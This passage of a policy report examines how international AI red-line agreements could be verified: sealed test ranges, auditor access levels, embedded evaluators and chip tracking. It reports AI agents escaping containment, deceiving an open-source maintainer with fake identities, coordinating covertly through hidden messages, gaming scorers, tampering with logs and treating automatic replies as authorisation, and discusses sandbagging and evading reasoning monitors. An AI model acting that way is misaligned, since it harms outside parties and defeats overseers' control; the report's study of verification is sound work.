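| Elicitation | Specialists in AI agents and in the field of the red line | Repeated trial runs, up to 100 million tokens each on The Last Ones |
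| Build and run the tasks | Security engineers, outside reviewers | A sealed network, live monitoring, hundreds of dollars per run |
| Score and read transcripts | Experts who can follow an attack | Software for searching long records |
| Report | Statisticians, people who can judge what is safe to publish | Secure storage for the full version |

These specialists cannot simply move from one red line to the next. AISI has separate groups for hacking, for chemical and biological risks and for deceptive behaviour, among others. Its technical team already had more than 30 researchers in May 2024, well before it built these ranges. Tests for weapons of mass destruction are especially hard to staff. AISI argued in 2024 that state testers have an advantage because they can draw on national security expertise. An international body would have to persuade governments to share some of that expertise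 with foreigners, or leave those tests to national institutes.

### When the test itself causes harm

AISI's hacking exercise of July 2026 shows why the environment has to be sealed. AISI tested seven models on two ranges, and in 10 of 122 runs the agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 19 in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

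In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

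AISI had left internet access on so the agents could download tools. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. Some of the agents also had faulty instructions that made the task appear impossible to solve within its limits. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. However, AISI had not forbidden the agents to deceive people or to use the internet in other ways.

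The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. The activity also made the results less reliable, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so those runs were no longer independent.

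A verifier would need stricter containment. It should load the necessary tools in advance and block internet access unless testers can justify a particular connection. Live monitors should be able to stop a run the moment an agent leaves the permitted area. Someone should also confirm beforehand that the agent can solve the task within the rules. AISI has adopted or promised similar measures. It ran Zero Energy offline and monitored the models separately, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

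The sealed environment has to withstand attacks from inside, too. AISI's agents did not try to break out of theirs, but in the same month OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the company's own tests and broke into the software platform Hugging Face. An international body would also need to agree in advance on who pays for damage and whom to warn, since the agents it tests could attack someone in a country not involved in the test.

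Sealing the test off from the internet makes it less realistic. Human attackers use the internet, and a model tested without it may do worse than it would for an attacker.

### Simulating the outside world

After the July incident, AISI looked for a safer way to test whether models would attack targets outside the permitted area. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports tests run with a tool called Petri. In Petri, other language models simulate the computer systems and people that the tested model deals with, so the tested model's actions don't reach a real machine.

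GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

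Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Anyone drafting a red line against "unauthorised" attacks would have to decide whether such a reply counts as authorisation. The two older models never asked, so a test that rewarded asking for permission would have ranked Astra above models that attacked less often.

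Simulation removes the danger to outsiders, but the model may notice that its surroundings are artificial. AISI considers this the main limitation of the Astra results. It thinks Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation, but the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often that would happen.

### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a fail

A model fails a red-line test if it shows the forbidden ability and passes otherwise. Once experts have checked the transcript for shortcuts and faulty settings, a fail is hard to dispute. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, produced the correct password code 12 times. A pass may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

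Weak elicitation is the most common reason for a false pass. Testers can reduce the risk by raising the budget until the score stops improving, trying several scaffolds and publishing results for each budget. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, as it was for Mythos Preview, they should report it as a minimum. AISI treats even its Zero Energy results as minimums, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on them.

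Tests can also become too easy to measure the most capable models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. In May 2026 it warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it could place Mythos Preview only at "at least 16 hours". METR could therefore say that this model had crossed a red line set at 8 hours, but not whether it had crossed one set at 40.

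The remedy is to build harder tests before anyone needs them, which is difficult when models improve so quickly. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it. A verification body would need to hold several tests in reserve and keep them secret so that developers could not train models on them.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to fix. Apollo Research, a British group that studies deception by AI, and OpenAI reported a joint experiment in September 2025. During training, the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. These figures exclude cases in which the model recognised the test but did not mention it in its reasoning.

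Awareness of being tested matters most for limits on behaviour, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will still pass. For limits on capability, this awareness is a problem only if the model also underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In practice, tests are hard to hide from a capable agent. When AISI put an agent in one of its sealed environments in early 2026, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator despite AISI's initial precautions.

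Evaluators have proposed making the test environment more realistic and comparing a model's behaviour in runs where it mentions being tested with its behaviour in the rest. AISI has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging, and it studies models' internal calculations for signs that do not appear in their outputs. It also builds tests from past incidents, as it did with Astra. But it concedes that finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown is still unsolved.

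Several of these methods rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and that reasoning may be becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade monitoring of their reasoning. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the models to try, and the company found no sign that they hid messages in ordinary text. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

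Still, a verifier could no longer accept a clean chain of thought without other evidence. A model whose reasoning mentions tests less often than before might be noticing fewer tests, or it might be writing down less of what it notices. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. To look for evidence beyond the written reasoning, testers would have to examine the model's internal calculations, which requires far deeper access than an ordinary customer has.

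## The access a verifier needs, and who can grant it

A verifier cannot check most red lines using only the public product. Each deeper level of access lets the verifier test another kind of claim, but it also exposes another secret that thieves or rivals could obtain.

| Access | Red-line claims a verifier can test | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The system on sale refuses to help with weapons | Very little, but the developer sees the verifier's questions |
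| Interface with safeguards off | The model cannot carry out a cyberattack or copy itself | A login to an unrestricted model |
| Reasoning traces and logs | The model has not tried to deceive its supervisors or leave its permitted area | Customer data, research plans, text that rivals could train on |
| Fine-tuning and model internals | The model has no hidden ability that a little training would bring out | The weights |
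| Training checkpoints, pipelines and staff | Nobody is building what the agreement forbids | The recipe for the next model |

### From the public product to the training run

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for giving auditors more access than a customer has. With black-box access, an auditor chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs, as a customer does. As of January 2024, outside auditors of the leading models were not publicly known to have received anything more, apart from some general documents. An auditor with only this access can try a tiny share of the possible inputs and may miss a rare failure. When the system blocks a request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them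 without fixing the underlying fault.

The developer can usually see the verifier's test questions, because the verifier has to send them to the developer's servers. This is a problem if the verifier wants to keep some tests secret. It could ask the developer not to record its queries, but then it would have to trust the company it is supposed to check.

With the safeguards off, testers can check limits on capability, as AISI does in its hacking tests. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off a stolen login as soon as it notices the theft. METR's *Updates* disclose that in 2026 attackers stole one of the testing group's keys to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

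Knowing how the system is built also helps testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, to learn how the system fitted together. It later found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. When the team combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time.

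Testers need a model's reasoning traces, meaning its full chain of thought, to judge why it did something. Logs of its past work record what it did when nobody was testing it, so they partly avoid the problem of models recognising tests. Developers have begun to share this material. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. Companies have a commercial reason to be careful with raw chains of thought, because a rival can train its own model on them.

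White-box access lets testers examine the model itself, including its weights and the calculations it makes as it runs. For example, this helps them find inputs that get past a model's refusals. Suppose testers are looking for 20 tokens that, added to a forbidden request, make the model answer it. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings, and testers with black-box access can only try some of them and observe the results. White-box access also lets testers compute a gradient, a calculation run backwards through the model that shows how small changes to the input would affect the output. One such calculation roughly estimates the effect of each of the 2 million possible single-token swaps, and the testers then try the most promising ones.

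Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. If a model fails a task but succeeds after training on a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already, and either its safety training or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) was hiding it. That makes fine-tuning one of the better ways to counter sandbagging. But with enough training, testers could teach the model a skill it never had, so an agreement would have to cap the amount of training, just as it would have to state a token budget.

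None of this requires handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model through an intermediary but cannot copy it. According to their comparison, auditors can still use all the testing techniques. For most red lines, a verifier probably shouldn't ask for more access to the model than this.

To check compliance with limits on development, a verifier needs training records, code, earlier checkpoints and conversations with the people who did the work, because the finished model may contain no trace of a violation. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access. It can't replace the other kinds of access, because the verifier can't run tests without the model.

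*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works however the system is built, and carries less risk than deeper access. Black-box access may be enough for routine checks that a product still refuses certain requests, but it would be a poor basis for certifying that a model lacks an ability.

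### How much an audit can rule out

By 2026 the debate had shifted from whether auditors need inside access to how much confidence a given amount of access justifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. This is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as the baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and consider company-wide risks. The paper calls for the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

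At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company they audit. This level matters most for an agreement between rivals, because each government mainly worries that the other side will lie. Brundage and colleagues consider neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 technically or organisationally feasible yet. Governments signing a red-line agreement now would therefore have to accept some risk that a determined developer could fool the inspectors, or limit the agreement to claims that inspectors can check by other means.

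The company-wide view includes models that a company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a model update.

Inside access does at least allow an auditor to disagree on the merits. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that automates AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, so outsiders still have to take part of the argument on trust.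 METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

### Protecting the secrets

Bringing inspectors to sensitive material is usually safer than sending the material to them. They can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, using the developer's computers, with no way to copy files out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only some members of an audit team should see the most sensitive information, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarize material that even those members should not read. The auditors would then need a way to check the summary, particularly if the developer's own model wrote it.

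Vetting staff helps protect an audit from both spies and conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry. Vetting would be harder for an international body, because several governments would have to trust its inspectors.

A verifier can also limit what information leaves the company. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a shorter or redacted version to everyone else. Under a red-line agreement, foreign governments might receive only the test used, the score and whether the model crossed the threshold.

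The disputes are about what counts as a secret. A source in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* said that information a company treats as vital intellectual property may also be needed to judge the risk. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models (the design of the network) from METR. This is understandable, since a rival would learn a lot from it. But the architecture can affect how much of a model's reasoning appears as readable text, which a verifier that relies on the chain of thought would want to know.

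Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has a sensible rule for redactions. According to TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removal affects its conclusions. The rule for interviews is much stricter. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This would severely restrict an inspector looking for a hidden programme, because an employee's statement may be the only evidence.

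### Access by invitation

Most government testing depends on agreements that either side can end. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Testing by the British institute is also voluntary, and until September 2026 it routinely received new models from the leading American companies before their public release.

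On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

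The wider reason came out on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). An American official said the US government wanted to secure its own systems before the models went to partners, and described this as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Astra, unless American testers had already finished testing the model.

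enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, relaying Politico, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had to choose between shutting out one of the best-funded government testers in the world and annoying the White House. Anthropic seems to have complied with the White House. When it launched Mythos 5.1, it had said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible. The timing was bad for Britain, whose prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the UN that week proposing a leading role for AISI in AI safety.

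On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn its request, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change and announced it in a speech the next day. When Bloomberg asked him whether it would last, he replied that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when you depend on someone else's technology, NDTV Profit reports, but he was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. AISI had published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December, so it was getting access to at least some of them.

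A verification body needs more than the developer's consent. AISI had good relations with both companies but lost access to new models because the US government, which has power over them, objected. A request from Washington was enough, even though AISI belongs to a close ally. Bloomberg reports that the US government went further earlier in 2026, when it stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. An order like that could exclude most of an international inspectorate's staff, even if the tests took place in California.

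### Laws that compel access

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as chatbots. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer complies or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

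The Commission's first binding requests have been for information, a milder step than demanding access to a model. If it goes further, developers could contest the scope of Article 92, which mentions interfaces and source code but not training checkpoints or interviews with staff. The power also exists to enforce the Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not list prohibited abilities, so a model could cross a red line without its developer breaking the Act. The rules mainly cover models on the European market, so a developer may be able to keep a model out of the Commission's reach by using it only internally.

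The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's regulators can also examine the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Some services need a security assessment before launch. But the rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a company while it develops a model. They may not apply to a company that only publishes its model's weights, because that does not clearly count as providing a service.

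In the United States, some states have taken up audits. Illinois has SB 315, and California has considered two bills that OpenAI supports. SB 813 would build infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405 deals with standards for AI auditors. A state audit law would be most useful to an international verifier if it let auditors share their findings abroad, which the federal government might well oppose. At the federal level, access is still voluntary. Six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In October the government's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but those reports would cover only problems the developer had already noticed.

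None of these laws gives an international body a right of entry. Such a body would need a treaty that creates one, or national authorities willing to use their powers on its behalf. The second route would be quicker in Europe, but the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so the Commission would not be free to pass on everything it learned.

### Evaluators inside the companies

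In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged on 12 September to do the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic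 grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is also creating two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more access and can publish without permission. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. So the evaluator working on one of the least disputed red lines has some of the weakest rights, though Anthropic has said it will consider expanding them after the review.

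OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, a non-profit that studies how to evaluate AI, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. That includes material from the deepest level of access, but only for defined projects:

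- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would be able to detect an attempt.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
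- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

TheZvi welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, the company limits whom they can talk to, and nobody is checking whether it follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar complaints. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them much more. The published terms support the researchers' main point, though their dismissal gives them a grievance. An evaluator who can examine one training run cannot tell whether a company is keeping to a limit across all of them.

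Even the Anthropic arrangement is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, which keeps examiners permanently inside the largest banks, but Krell points out that big banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate.

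Evaluators' independence is also a problem, because companies choose their evaluators and some evaluators want their business. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. A government-funded verification body would avoid this conflict of interest.

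### What the Hugging Face logs revealed

The best example so far of what outsiders can learn from inside access is the investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems.

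The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. According to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, they communicated through Artifactory, the internal store where they downloaded software. OpenAI's investigation established that agents had been leaving each other notes there since May, during training, and that by the end of that month they had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July. On 8 July the agents began writing messages in its folder names.

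METR's team could reconstruct what happened next. One agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others found it within hours. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. They shared tools and stolen credentials and handed each other tasks. While it was active, a single agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents whose records were sampled, nine had received work that could be traced to it.

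The logs also contained evidence of a motive. Many agents believed that their test tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours they had developed a method that worked on every task, and that they then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it. Hugging Face could have established from its own records that someone had broken in, but not why, or how the attackers divided up the work.

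The records are strong evidence of how the agents behaved. They show them attacking an outside organisation without authorisation, and the investigators could study whether the agents knew that their developer would object. But under the Beijing list, a cyberattack crosses the red line only if it causes serious financial loss or equivalent harm. To establish that, a verifier would need evidence from the victim as well as the attacking agents' logs.

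The investigation had limits that a verifier would want to remove. It covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the weeks in May when agents first learned to pass notes. OpenAI also controlled the redactions, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from exceptions marked in the report.

Finding the cause would take longer and require more access. In July 2026, before the investigation, METR published a proposal listing questions for this kind of inquiry, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, but the team had six days. In an archived thread in The Code, a writer who is apparently one of the investigators claims only "some understanding of the events" and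 a good overall picture of how the agents reasoned about certain questions.

According to the same thread, the investigators used AI systems to help them and had no strong reason to believe that these would sabotage the work. They might not be able to assume that with more capable models. The agents had also tried to tamper with logs while trying to fool the scorer. A verifier relying on logs should therefore have the developer copy them, as they are written, to a system that the agents cannot reach. It would also need to know that the developer had handed over the logs from every computer that runs its models.

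## Checking computing sites and finding undeclared models

A model test covers only the model that the developer submits. AISI's Zero Energy results are evidence about two OpenAI models, but not about anything else on OpenAI's servers. A developer could submit a harmless model and keep a dangerous one for itself, or pass the test and then release a different model. A verifier therefore has to find out what other models exist and whether the model in use is the one it tested.

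Baker and colleagues break the problem down into four claims, all of which have to be true:

- The developer really did the work it declared, such as a particular training run.
- The declared models pass the agreed tests.
- Known data centres are not doing undeclared work on the side.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or enough scattered chips to serve as one.

Model tests cover only declared models. A cheat will look for the weakest check. If a verifier has a 95% chance of catching undeclared work in known data centres but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, it should expect the cheat to build a hidden one.

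Asking developers to report their models is a start. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the FRONTIER Act, an American bill of July 2026 under which developers would send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But self-reporting does not replace outside checks, as the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. To prove that it has no models beyond those it reports, a developer has to account for everything it could have used to make one.

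Most proposals for finding undeclared models rely on tracking compute, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips. These are easier to track than model weights, which fit on a few disks, or electricity, which has many other uses.

### How many chips a forbidden run takes

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 of these per second, and training might use 40% of that capacity. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would do 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach the limit in about 29 days. With 1,000 chips, it would take about 8 years. At this limit, a verifier can mostly ignore small sites, as long as they are not working together.

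Many proposals set the limit lower. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which have a fixed limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest is in the draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). The table combines the arithmetic above with what Koopmanschap and Barten say about how visible each size of site is.

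| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 10^24 | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10 months | 3 days | Large cooling plant, usually visible from space |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 10 months | Fits in a 12-metre container |

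A site that can exceed a limit of 10^26 operations within a few months is big enough to spot from above, but one that can exceed a limit of 10^24 in a month can look like a hotel.

### Keeping count of the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart advise governments to track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Very few companies can make these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

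Owners would register their chips, say where they keep them and report every sale. Inspectors would visit the sites, check the serial numbers of a random sample, and install cameras to make sure that nobody removes or swaps chips. None of this needs new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into data centres.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but has identified the data centres housing only 15% of them. It searched only for large data centres. Governments could probably trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. A tenth of that million would be enough for the 29-day run. The unaccounted-for chips probably belong to many owners, so the largest hidden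 cluster is likely to contain fewer than a million.

Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing its reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can make another chip answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart suspect that current chips are not secure enough to prevent this.

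### Searching for hidden sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups methods partly by how much help they need from the suspected country. Satellite surveillance needs none. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is the best clue. A site with 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and buildings of that size rarely have a row of cooling towers outside.

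There is little evidence on how well satellite images reveal data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may well do better, and four misses are too few to establish the smallest data centre that can be detected.

Electricity records can reveal sites that draw a large, steady load day and night, if the power company cooperates. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. An owner can also hide a site, for example by disguising its cooling equipment. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

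### Accounting for what known chips do

A verifier can use compute accounting to check what the chips in a known data centre are doing. The operator keeps a register of every job, and the verifier checks enough of it to conclude that the unexplained chip time is too short for a violation.

A data centre with 100,000 chips working all year at the rate assumed above performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. A forbidden run of 10^26 operations would be about 8% of that, so the verifier has to account for more than 92% of the work. If the limit were 10^24, it would have to account for more than 99.9%. An owner of several data centres could also spread one forbidden run across the unexplained time at each of them, so the verifier has to add up the unexplained time at all of them.

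Even honest operators may declare less work than their chips performed. In Scher and Thiergart's illustration, a company declares a training run of 10^25 operations although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. The declared total then omits a third of the chips' work. If a dishonest operator could pass off a third of the year's work in the example as repeated calculations, it would have enough computing for four forbidden runs. The verifier could look for jobs that ran suspiciously slowly or used too much power, but this requires modelling that Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

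Recomputing samples is a more direct check. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings. The verifier picks some segments at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and compares the result with the record. As with repeated test runs, if a fraction p of the segments is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one is

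1 − (1 − p)^k

If 5% of the segments are false, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks does not depend on the length of the record, so the verifier has to repeat only about 0.6% of a run with 10,000 segments.

Smaller violations take more checks to detect. In the example data centre, a forbidden run of 10^24 would take up about 0.08% of the year's work, so the verifier would need about 3,800 checks. If a recomputation exposes only 80% of false segments, 59 checks are no longer enough and the verifier needs 74. The operator has to hand over a fingerprint of the whole record before it learns which segments the verifier will pick. Otherwise, it could prepare those segments properly and fake the rest.

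A more basic weakness is that sampling can only test what is in the record. If an operator trains a second model and doesn't record it, the verifier has no false segments to find. Verifiers therefore also need an independent measure of how much work the chips did.

The recomputing also needs a place that both governments trust. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster where the verifier supplies and guards the computers and the developer's side controls what information leaves the building. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, one workable scheme would combine a shared data centre of this kind with special monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres.

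### Monitoring the network and the chips

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a monitoring device that would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It fingerprints all the traffic and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. The verifier can later pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work. With 3,200 requests, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in 1,000.

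The device splits the light in the optical cables so that each side can watch what the other's equipment does without having to trust the other's processors. It also rewrites the technical labels on the traffic and changes the traffic's timing, since an operator could hide messages in either. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

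The device would make it harder to send the results of a secret training run out of the building over the network, but it would not stop the run itself. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying out disks, and the device would not cover undeclared data centres.

A cruder method is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. A large training run needs thousands of chips to share updates constantly, while a chatbot can run on a small group of chips that sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, the limit might also block legitimate services that handle images or video.

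Reinforcement learning could get around this limit. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* explains that much of this kind of training consists of running the model and scoring its attempts, which requires little communication between chips. A developer could do 95% of the work on monitored chips and calculate the model's updates at a secret site with the other 5% of the chips. For a project with 100,000 chips, that site would need only 5,000, too few for Clymer's classifier to detect. However, the monitored chips would have to keep loading new versions of the model, which a verifier could notice by checking which model they were running.

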